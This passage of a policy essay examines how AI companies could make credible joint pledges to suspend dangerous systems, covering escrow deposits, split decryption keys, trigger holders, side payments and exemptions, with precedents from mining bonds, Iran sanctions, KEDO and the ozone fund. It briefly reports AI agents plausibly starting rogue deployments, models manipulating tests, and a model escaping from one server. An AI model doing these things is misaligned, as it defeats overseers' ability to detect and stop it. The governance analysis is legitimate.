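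Depositing shares would let the company keep its cash. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a deposit of $11.3 billion would take about 136 million shares. But their price would probably fall when news of a breach came out. A 40 per cent fall would leave the escrow agent with shares worth $6.8 billion, although it would also punish the company's owners. Forfeited shares could also give a rival votes in the company. Anthropic has non-voting shares, held mainly by business partners. But these generally become voting shares when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale.

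A company could instead pledge its contracts for computing capacity. Losing them would make the suspended system harder to run, which a fine does not do directly. However, capacity would be cheap during a joint suspension because every other party would have some to spare, so the deposit would be worth least when it was needed. Handing the capacity to a rival could also speed up that rival's training.

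An access key makes cheating harder, whereas a cash deposit makes it more expensive. The company encrypts the model's parameters, and engineers split the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, so that no holder can use a part alone. If five bodies each held a part and any three parts could unlock the model, two bodies could disappear or refuse without locking it forever. A single part is useless to a thief, which makes it the best hostage by Williamson's test. But it is difficult to prove that the company hasn't kept an unencrypted copy. Until inspectors can confirm that, a key should supplement a cash deposit, not replace it.

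### What happened to other bonds

A federal law of 1977 requires American coal companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine. The bond must cover what the regulator would have to pay to restore the land if the company didn't, and the regulator releases it in stages as the restoration progresses. If the bond is large enough, a company gains nothing by leaving the land unrestored.

Regulators have often accepted too little financial security. Some states let financially strong coal companies guarantee their own bonds without handing over anything. When Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in 2015, it had $411 million of these guarantees in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. When the owner of Colorado's Summitville gold mine went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million, and the clean-up cost well over $100 million.

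Oil and gas wells on federal land had an older version of the same problem. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied these bonds in 2019, the minimum for a lease was still the $10,000 set in 1960. It found that bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, while restoring a well cost between about $20,000 and $145,000. Even if an operator was certain to forfeit a $2,100 bond, it could save almost $18,000 by abandoning a well that would cost $20,000 to restore.

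Under rules from 1997, the European Union could require deposits from euro countries with excessive budget deficits and later turn the deposits into fines. Finance ministers had to approve each step, and in 2003 they shelved the cases against France and Germany. Under a 2011 reform, a proposed fine took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. When Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the European Commission itself recommended fines of zero, and by then no country had paid a fine for its deficit.

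The mining bonds failed because *D* was too small, and the European deposits failed because *p* was close to zero. AI companies judging one another would probably act like the finance ministers, each of whom knew that his own country might be next, which is a strong reason to give the decision to an outsider.

### Who declares the trigger

A suspension pledge has to settle who may declare a system dangerous enough for everyone to stop, what standard they must apply, and how long passes before the decision takes effect. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, divides such powers into the same three elements, though she was writing about UN sanctions.

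A company trust is one possible holder of the trigger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to consist of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that this majority is four out of seven and that the Trust can stop company decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. The policy does not let the Trust order the shutdown of a running model, so it would have to work through the directors it appoints.

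That may not be enough. One of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the Trust's three directors had voted for a suspension and the other three against, the chief executive would normally have broken the tie. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's later share-sale filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The trustees also cannot order a rival to stop, however independent they are.

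Embedded evaluators would learn of a danger sooner. Amodei wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He did not propose giving them the power to stop anything. A pledge could give them that power by making their report the trigger for a suspension.

Outside reviewers who work from documents are probably too slow to trigger a suspension. Anthropic asks them to comment on a risk report within 30 days of receiving it. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, and these reviews were published on October 20 and November 5. A pledge could still apply Anthropic's useful rules on reviewer independence to embedded evaluators. Under those rules, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic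 and similar developers.

Alaga and Schuett suggested a common auditor, and the evaluator METR is already close to being one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very robust. A common auditor can apply one standard to all four companies, but any weakness in its methods affects all four audits.

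A regulator has the clearest legal authority. It can act without the company's consent, as the US government did with its export order in June 2026. But a regulator's decisions are also the most subject to political pressure, and its power usually stops at the country's borders.

An automatic rule suspends any system that scores above the agreed mark, leaving no room for discretion. Suppose an auditor tests five companies' systems every week, and a safe system fails 1 per cent of the time. The auditor would run 260 tests a year and get 2.6 false alarms. If a system had to fail two independent tests, there would be one false alarm in about 38 years, but a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems would then catch only 81 per cent. Anthropic also warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. Repeating the test would not help in that case.

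| Trigger holder | False alarms | Missed alarms | Capture | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company trust | Probably rare, since its own company pays for them | Likely if managers control what it learns | By founders or shareholders | One company, through its board |
| Embedded evaluators | Fewer, because they can check details on the spot | Fewer, because they see unfinished work | By daily contact and hopes of a job | Only what a contract or law grants |
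| Common auditor | One mistake can stop everyone | One blind spot affects everyone | By the companies that pay it | Contracts, with some antitrust risk |
| Regulator | Possible for political reasons | Likely without expert staff and access | By industry or politicians | Strong, but mostly national |
| Automatic rule | Depends on errors in the test | Any danger the test doesn't measure | While the parties are writing the test | The contract or law that adopts it |

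Embedded evaluators seem best placed to notice a danger, and a regulator seems best placed to order a suspension. Until a regulator has that power, the parties could agree that a report from the evaluators starts a short countdown, after which they must suspend every covered system unless a large majority of them votes against it. The United Nations used a similar design for sanctions on Iran.

### The Iran sanctions nobody could veto

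In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other governments knew that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions. They therefore reversed the question before the Security Council. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, set out the procedure:

1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
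2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief.
3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically after the thirtieth day.

A veto could now only end the relief. Galbraith argues that such powers make wary states more willing to sign, because they know they can get out.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. On September 19, the resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine members against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. By the end of the month the sanctions were legally back, at least in the view of most Council members, though Russia and China objected.

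The standard was low. Britain's representative said a state only had to give notice of what it "believes", although France also cited years of reports by international inspectors. Galbraith thought such a low threshold was worth its risks in Iran's case but wanted a higher one for most future resolutions. A low threshold is less risky in a joint suspension, because a company that gives notice has to switch off its own systems too. The risk remains serious if that company earns little from AI, so the parties might require two notices or a deposit from the accuser.

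Pledges should also specify who loses the right to invoke them. In 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution endorsing the deal named it as a participant and that leaving had not changed this. Most other members rejected the claim, and the sanctions didn't return that year. A company that has withdrawn from a pledge, or broken it, could make the same argument unless the text rules it out.

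The 2025 trigger worked, but enforcement largely stalled. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions expired. In April 2026 they apparently opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair or expert panel in September. A deposit avoids this weakness if the escrow agent already has the money and can pay it out without another vote.

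Iran's response shows the danger of imposing the whole penalty at once. Iran moved to suspend its latest inspection agreement after the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions weren't the only cause, since Britain says inspectors had lacked access to the nuclear sites since June 2025, when Iran and Israel were at war. But a company that has lost its entire deposit has less reason to let inspectors in or to switch its system off again. An escrow agent could instead take part of the deposit for the first breach and more for each further week the system stays on, provided the first part alone is large enough to satisfy *pD* ≥ *G*.

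## Paying those who lose most by stopping

A deposit can keep a company from breaking a pledge, but it gives the company no reason to sign one that would leave it worse off. A market leader may lose far more from a joint suspension than a small rival does, even if both suspend their systems for the same month.

### The leader's price

In the original two-firm example, each firm earned 10 a month and each running system caused each firm 6 in expected harm. Suppose A, the leader, earns 16 instead.

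| | Both run | Both stop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16 − 12 = 4 | 0 | −4 |
| **B** | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | +2 |

A side payment compensates a party that suspends its system so that it is not worse off for doing so. Suppose A needs at least 4 a month to agree to stop. B gains only 2 from the stop and won't pay more than that, so an outsider must supply the other 2.

The firms would not need outside money if A's lead were smaller. If A earned 14, it would lose 2 by stopping, and B could cover that loss with the 2 it would gain. If A earns more than 14, the two firms together lose by stopping, and a suspension makes sense only if it also protects other people. Suppose each system causes the public 5 a month in expected harm. A joint stop would then be worth 10 a month to the public, which would still gain 8 after the government paid the missing 2.

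If a third firm, C, earns 10 and runs an equally harmful system, A gets 16 − 18 = −2 when all three run. A would then gain 2 from a stop that included everyone, so it would need no payment.

The payer can't easily check A's price. Auditors can confirm that A earns 16, but its estimate of the harm is partly a matter of judgement. If A puts the harm from each system at 4 instead of 6, it nets 8 with both running, so it can ask for 8. A company that dismisses the danger, or pretends to, can therefore ask for more than one that takes it seriously.

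Governments would have the same difficulty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development by two countries. In its baseline, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. But the figures for each country's stakes, strategic or otherwise, have no evidence behind them, so a side payment based on them would be little better than a guess.

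### When the party that breaks the deal pays

A side payment would persuade A to sign the agreement, but not to comply with it. If A secretly restarts while B is off, it gets 16 + 3 − 6 = 13, compared with 4 for complying.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors, models agreements that deal with both problems. Two players do best by adopting different technologies, but one technology is more profitable. The player who gets the better one pays the player who accepts the worse one, and a player who breaks the agreement must compensate the other. Simulated players tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, so the researchers can see which kinds of agreement last.

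Suppose A would lose its side payment and owe B 9 if it cheated. A would then get 13 − 9 = 4, the same as for complying. The compensation would raise B's payoff from stopping alone from −9 to 0. This holds only if someone always detects the breach and collects the money. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) points out that earlier models of this kind assume an institution that enforces the transfer. Its main conclusion is that getting players to join matters as much as getting them to comply. A severe penalty might keep every signatory honest but also deter the leader from signing.

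*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) includes a strategy in which a player signs an agreement, accepts compensation when the other side owes it, and refuses to pay when it owes compensation itself. A pledge can guard against this by requiring each party to pay its contribution before the suspension begins.

In the 2020 model, an agreement is fair if both parties get the same benefit from honouring it. If A and B both stop without a side payment, each gets 0, so the agreement is fair by that standard. But A would refuse, because it gives up 4 and B gives up nothing. A side payment has to reflect what each party had before the agreement as well as what it gets under it.

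### Who might pay

**Rivals** have an obvious reason to contribute, but B's limit is 2. If there were several rivals, each would prefer the others to pay. The payment would also look like a bribe to leave the market. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court let regulators challenge a drug company's payments to competitors that had agreed to delay cheaper versions of its product. AI companies would be wise to get legal permission before making similar payments.

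**Governments** are the most natural source of the missing money, because they represent the people who would suffer most of the harm. The objection is that taxpayers would be rewarding a company for no longer endangering them. European law applies a "polluter pays" principle to nuclear waste, and many people would want the same for AI. A government could also order the company to stop, but it may still owe compensation, as Germany did.

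**Insurers** would contribute only if they would otherwise have to pay for the accident. In the earlier example, each system had a 1 per cent monthly chance of causing a loss of 600, so an insurer that covered the whole loss would save 6 a month on average for each system that stopped. If the policy paid at most 200, the insurer would save 2, and if the policy excluded AI accidents, it would save nothing.

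Users are unlikely to pay extra when they lose a service, but they could contribute beforehand through a levy on subscriptions. A 1 per cent levy collected for a year would replace about three and a half days of revenue. Most of the money would come from the leader's own customers, so the levy would shift little of the cost to anyone else.

Compensation could be very large. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* lists $4.5 billion in grants for a programme that has helped 144 countries give up dangerous chemicals since 1991. Anthropic's revenue exceeds that every month, at about $5.7 billion. A payer wouldn't have to replace all of that revenue, but a government could compensate a leading developer for weeks much more easily than for years.

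### The developer's loss and the customer's

A developer and its customers lose different things when an AI system is suspended. Suppose a clinic pays $1,000 a month for an AI tool that saves it $3,000 a month in staff time. If the developer suspends the tool, it loses up to $1,000 a month in income. The clinic loses the $3,000 saving but keeps the $1,000 fee, so it is $2,000 a month worse off. Compensating the developer would not cover the clinic's loss.

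Paying the clinic does little to persuade the developer to sign, but it may make the suspension easier to sustain, because customers who expect compensation have less reason to lobby against it or switch to a system it doesn't cover. If the developer already owes the clinic damages under their contract, the fund should pay for that claim only once, rather than compensating both of them.

Instead of giving customers money, a fund could pay for temporary staff or for access to an older model that is safe to run. Several governments have replaced lost electricity in much the same way.

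### North Korea's reactors

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze reactors that could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to misuse, and to supply heavy oil until the first was ready. Under the terms in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea had to complete the freeze within a month, under inspection. Oil deliveries would begin within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. North Korea would get the key nuclear parts for the new reactors only after fully complying with its inspection agreement, and it would finish dismantling the old reactors only when the new ones were complete.

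The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion, more than the United States was willing to pay alone, so it founded a consortium called KEDO with South Korea and Japan. South Korea offered 70 per cent of the cost and Japan about $1 billion (Aoki 2017, *KEDO*). North Korea was supposed to repay the money over 20 years without interest, but some members doubted it ever would.

The oil caused trouble sooner. The US Secretary of State told Congress that the project would cost America $20 million to $30 million a year, an estimate that proved far too low. Republicans who disliked the deal had just won control of Congress. Even with the European Union contributing $15 million a year, the oil often arrived late.

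Inspectors monitored the frozen reactors for about eight years. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb. Oil shipments and construction gradually stopped, and KEDO closed in 2006 without completing either of the reactors it was building. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that year.

The payment had bought a halt, but only at the facilities under the freeze. A company paid to suspend one AI model could likewise move its customers to another that was just as dangerous. A side payment should therefore require that every system above the agreed test score be off, rather than only the products named in a list.

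### Reactors in Europe

Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009 because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership. World Nuclear News' *EU advised to take stock of decommissioning contributions* reports that the EU agreed to help with what it called an "exceptional social, economic and financial burden". This support would total €3.8 billion by 2020. About €1.8 billion was for Lithuania's Ignalina plant, €1.1 billion for Kozloduy in Bulgaria and €0.8 billion for Bohunice in Slovakia, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016).

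Until 2013 the EU paid separately for dismantling the plants and for replacing some of the energy they had supplied. This distinction is similar to the one between a developer and its customers.

The reactors closed, but the clean-up has been slow and expensive. Between 2011 and 2016, Lithuania's completion date slipped by nine years to 2038. The estimated cost for the three countries rose by 40 per cent from 2010, to €5.7 billion. The auditors concluded that the funding had not created the right incentives for timely, cost-effective work, and they wanted the three countries to pay a larger share. The countries probably closed the reactors mainly to join the EU, so the case is better evidence that money can help countries bear the losses from stopping than that it can persuade them to stop.

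Germany ordered its nuclear plants to close in 2011 but did not agree on compensation for the utilities until ten years later. Months before the Fukushima accident that March, the government had agreed to let the plants run for longer, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. After the accident, it closed eight reactors immediately and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The utilities sued, and in 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out but ruled that they deserved compensation. In 2020 the court found the government's first attempt to compensate them inadequate.

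Germany and four nuclear operators settled in 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The money compensated the companies for electricity they could no longer generate, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and for investments they had made to extend the plants' lives. In return, they dropped their lawsuits and promised not to bring new ones, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Greentech Media reported that Vattenfall had claimed nearly €4.7 billion in international arbitration.

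A government that encouraged companies to build AI services and then ordered them to shut those services off might face similar claims. Germany's unit price is a useful model because it reduced much of the argument to counting units. An AI fund could pay a fixed amount for each unit of past use, minus the costs saved by shutting the service off.

Germany made an agreement in advance to close coal plants early. Its law required coal power to end by 2038, and it offered the main producers of lignite, a particularly dirty coal, money to stop sooner. The European Commission approved €2.6 billion for RWE in 2023, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023).

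### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer countries use the Multilateral Fund to cover much of the extra cost developing countries face in complying, so that joining the treaty doesn't hold back their development.

The fund's largest agreements have been with China, which in 2013 made 92 per cent of the developing world's HCFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and foam. The fund offered China up to $380 million to end most production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) sets out the terms. China would get $95 million over the first four years, and the fund would verify progress before awarding more. China also had to retire idle factories, and plants that took the money could not switch to making the same gases for uses outside the treaty. If China earned interest on the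 money, the fund would deduct it from later payments.

China's record already gave a reason to trust it with such a deal. According to the World Bank (2013), it had stopped producing two older groups of ozone-destroying chemicals, CFCs and halons, nearly three years early.

The fund now also helps countries cut HFCs, which replaced the older gases but warm the climate. Under the rules in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), HFC producers can claim lost profits, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling plants. A factory that makes refrigerators can claim the cost of changing to another gas, normally up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFC it used. Some small firms can claim 32 or 40 per cent more. Companies that had already changed gases with their own money can also apply for help with the next change. An AI fund should copy this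 last rule so that developers that suspend early can still claim compensation.

World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). This makes the fund the most encouraging precedent for a side payment, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers had found workable substitutes.

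Donors may still pay too little. During negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an expert panel's estimate that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments approved a replenishment of $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is little more than half the lower estimate.

### An oilfield nobody paid for

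Ecuador's Yasuní proposal sought payment for not starting to drill for oil, rather than for stopping. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels under a rainforest if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, half of what the oil was worth, and Ecuador would give up the other half. The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund for the money in 2010.

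By August 2013 the scheme had raised only $13 million in donations and $116 million in pledges, according to Americas Quarterly. The donations were 0.36 per cent of the target. Correa cancelled the offer, saying "We weren't asking for charity" (PBS, 2013), and opened the area to drilling.

Everyone would have benefited a little from the forest and the lower emissions, so each government could hope that the others would pay. Donors also had to trust that later presidents would keep the oil in the ground indefinitely. A month's suspension of an AI system would be easier to finance because it ends, but it could still fail if it relied on voluntary gifts after the danger appeared, since each government could again hope that the others would pay. The money should already be in the fund when the parties sign.

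Compensation sometimes matters less than a change in what people want. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to end drilling in the area without any such payment.

### Paid to create the problem

The worst hazard is that paying to remove something harmful can make it profitable to produce. Making HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also creates a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying the waste gas. Each tonne counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at €10 a credit, a factory earned €117,000 per tonne destroyed, many times what the destruction cost.

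Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that buyers would spend about €4.7 billion on credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, though the work probably cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from destroying the gas than from selling the refrigerant. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants under a similar scheme produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits from most projects in 2013.

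An AI company could respond in the same way. If a new company could build a suspect system for 3 and collect 4 for switching it off, it would have a reason to build one, even one that nobody wanted to use. An existing developer might also keep a dangerous model on sale because it expected compensation later.

The Multilateral Fund deals with this by setting cut-off dates. For HFCs, it won't pay for production or manufacturing capacity created after January 1, 2020 in some countries and January 1, 2024 in others. It also pays the cost of dealing with HFC-23, not the market value of the emissions avoided. An AI fund could limit payment to systems in use before negotiations became public, and cap it at the developer's audited loss. The audit would need updating as revenue grew, but it should still count only systems that met the cut-off.

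### Demands that rise

A party that has received one payment may ask for a larger one. The United States and Russia agreed to convert three Russian reactors that made plutonium but also heated nearby cities. They were to share the cost of about $150 million. In February 2000 Russia's atomic energy ministry decided that conversion was impractical and proposed replacing the reactors with fossil-fuel plants for up to $300 million, mostly at American expense, according to the environmental group Bellona (2001). The shutdown deadline passed, and the last of the three reactors ran until 2010.

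North Korea also made smaller demands. In 2001 it withdrew its workers from the KEDO site and asked for higher pay. Some KEDO members wanted to show that pressure wouldn't work, so KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan, even though this cost more than the raise. After the agreement collapsed, the United States supplied another $146 million in heavy oil under later nuclear talks, according to ReliefWeb. From Washington's point of view, it was paying a second time for the same halt.

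A suspended AI company would have strong bargaining power because it could restart within hours. The pledge should therefore fix the payment formula and a maximum before any trigger occurs, and the company should give up further claims when it accepts the money, as the German utilities did. A deposit also gives the payer some bargaining power. These terms don't help if the original estimate was an honest mistake, as it may have been with the Russian reactors. The parties could let an independent auditor revise the sum once, on evidence of higher costs, so that the company would gain nothing by threatening to restart.

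### Payment before performance

If an outsider paid A a full year's compensation in advance, A would receive 48 and could restart the next day. If the outsider paid at the end of each month, A could lose only 4 by restarting, but it would have to trust the outsider to keep paying. North Korea, for example, froze its reactors on time, but the oil it was promised in return arrived late.

Recipients take this risk seriously. Until 2014, a Lithuanian law prohibited the irreversible closure of Ignalina's first reactor before the money for the work was assured, even though the reactor had been off for years.

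An escrow agent could protect both sides by holding the full 48 from the start and releasing 4 after each month in which inspectors confirm that the system is off. The Agreed Framework used a similar sequence, with oil early and the most sensitive reactor parts last. The China deal did the same with money. Monthly payments suit a suspension particularly well because a developer can easily turn the system back on, whereas a country can't quickly rebuild a dismantled factory.

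Paying in kind is another, imperfect safeguard. Factories in Japan and South Korea received virtually all of the several billion dollars spent on KEDO's work, according to 38 North's *KEDO* (2021), so North Korea could not spend the money on weapons. But the consortium was left with two unfinished reactors and no way to get its money back. Paying for temporary staff to help an AI company's customers would be safer, because each month's help is useful even if the suspension collapses the next month.

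### Proposals for AI

No published scheme appears to compensate anyone for suspending a deployed AI system. Most plans for restraining AI, like the draft treaties of 2025, avoid the question by leaving existing systems on. *The Closing Window* (2026) does the same because it doesn't treat current models as catastrophically dangerous. If such models did appear, the plan would monitor their use, either by allowing only safe models to run or by checking for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons. A developer whose product failed that check would lose its income, as would one that had signed a suspension pledge.

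The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. Companies would make a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits if their income ever reached an extraordinary level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The money could help people who lost their jobs to AI and, in principle, customers during a suspension. But no company has come close to that level of income, so a fund that relied on the clause would be empty if a suspension were needed in the next few years.

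A commenter in an online discussion of emergency shutdowns has suggested a different arrangement, in which a regulator could switch off a model and the company could sue for damages if the shutdown was needless. This would make officials more careful and spare taxpayers from paying for a justified stop. It would also give developers a reason to collect good evidence that their systems were safe. But it would not bring A, the leader in the two-firm example, into a voluntary pledge. A's system is dangerous, so A could not recover damages and would still lose 4 a month by switching it off.

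## Exemptions for national security and essential services

Almost every party to a suspension pledge will ask to keep some systems running, because money can't make up for an ambulance that arrives too late or a missile warning that nobody reads in time, as it can for a developer's lost revenue.

Some exemption requests will be about danger to life, for instance where ambulance dispatchers use a system to decide which calls are urgent, and others will be about military or intelligence advantage. A hospital needs a system until its staff have another way to do the work, whatever a rival country does, whereas an army's need depends mostly on the rival. If two armies lose the same tool on the same day, neither gains on the other, although both may lose ground to a state outside the pledge. An exemption that saves lives can therefore make sense even if only one side gets it, but a one-sided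 military exemption mostly gives that side an advantage.

Outages in essential services can endanger lives. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. But many hospitals carried on with paper records, which suggests that they can do without much of their computing for a while. An AI tool that writes up a clinic's notes saves money, and few patients would be harmed if it were suspended for a month.

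### How large an exemption the other side can bear

In the two-firm example, suppose A switches off completely while B keeps a share *e* of its system running for exempt customers. If harm and lost business both grow in proportion to *e*, A suffers 6*e* in harm and loses 3*e* in business, for a payoff of −9*e*. With no pledge, its payoff would be −2. A should therefore keep the pledge only while *e* is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. B's payoff is 7*e*, so it gains from every extra use it can get exempted.

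Several small exemptions can together exceed that limit. If B exempts 8 per cent of its use for the armed forces, 4 per cent for hospitals, 9 per cent for banks and 3 per cent for safety research, the total is 24 per cent, and A would be better off with no pledge.

A can bear more if it has an exemption too. If A keeps a share *a* running and B keeps a share *b*, A gets

7*a* − 9*b*

If A exempts 10 per cent, it can accept an exemption of up to 30 per cent for B. If both firms exempt the same share, *a*, each gets −2*a*, which is better than −2 unless they exempt everything.

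This arithmetic assumes that harm grows with use, but a model that might escape could do so from a single military server. A would then suffer the full 6 in harm however small B's exemption was, and would get −6 − 3*e*, which is always worse than −2. Equal exemptions would be worse still. If both firms kept 10 per cent running, each would earn 1 and suffer 12, for a total of −11, because they would give up most of their income without removing the danger.

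### Exemptions that shrank and exemptions that lasted

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, is the best-documented case of a shrinking exemption. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it from January 2005, except for critical uses and for fumigating traded goods against pests. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that in 2004 governments approved more than 15,100 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, on the ground that farmers had no economically viable substitute. For 2006 they approved over 11,700 tonnes and another 3,000 provisionally.

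Neither users nor governments could grant their own exemptions. According to *Critical Use Exemption Information*, American users applied to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the government nominated the uses it supported, and the treaty's members authorised an amount for each year. Technical experts reviewed the nominations, and members had to take existing stockpiles into account. The United States had a baseline of 25,528 tonnes, according to *Other Regulatory Information*. Its exemption fell from about 37 per cent of that baseline for 2005 to under 1 per cent for 2016, and it requested none for 2017.

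The exemption for fumigating traded goods has no cap and needs no yearly approval from other countries, and worldwide use under it has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year. Use under the exemption that governments had to justify every year almost disappeared. Yearly review explains only part of this difference, because many importing countries require the fumigation and farmers found substitutes for other uses.

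The treaty's members treated at least one strategic industry the same way. They allowed Russia 85 tonnes of an ozone-destroying solvent for its aerospace industry in 2014, and encouraged Russia to finish phasing out the solvent by 2016.

Trade law gives governments much more freedom. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. No panel had interpreted the clause before 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025).

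The case arose because Russia had stopped Ukraine from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across the Russian border. Russia argued that once a country invoked the security exception, a WTO panel could not examine the matter further. The panel disagreed in its report, *Russia* (2019), deciding that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed and that a country must invoke the exception in good faith. In a review of the case, also titled *Russia*, Kawase summarises the panel's view that the article is "not totally self-judging". Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

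The ruling narrowed the exception in law more than in practice. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium protected national security. The United States denied that a panel could decide the question and appealed to a body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that anyone, including a private contractor, markets or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to armies and hospitals must still follow the Act for the hospital use. But if a pledge to suspend AI systems copied this exemption, an army could keep using a dangerous model after hospitals had lost access to it.

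| Exemption | Who decides | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All treaty members, with expert advice | Yearly amounts | Fell to almost nothing |
| Methyl bromide, traded goods | Each country | None | Roughly steady |
| Security exception in trade law | Each country, with limited review | None | Narrower in law, still broad in practice |
| Military exclusion in the AI Act | Written into the law | None | Unchanged |

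A pledge to suspend AI systems should leave the words "which it considers necessary" out of its exemptions, or each party will decide for itself how much to suspend.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

The American government's break with Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how dependent a military can become on a commercial model. In the dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models, President Trump told most agencies to stop using them immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The military used Claude mainly to sort and summarise intelligence reports, and was using it in the war on Iran.

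A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, called swapping the model simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the rest of the work was harder. Technicians had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software in turn, its replacement had to pass strict security reviews, and staff had to learn the new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones.

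In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The deadline for removing all Anthropic products slipped from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29 (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the move was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after the president's order.

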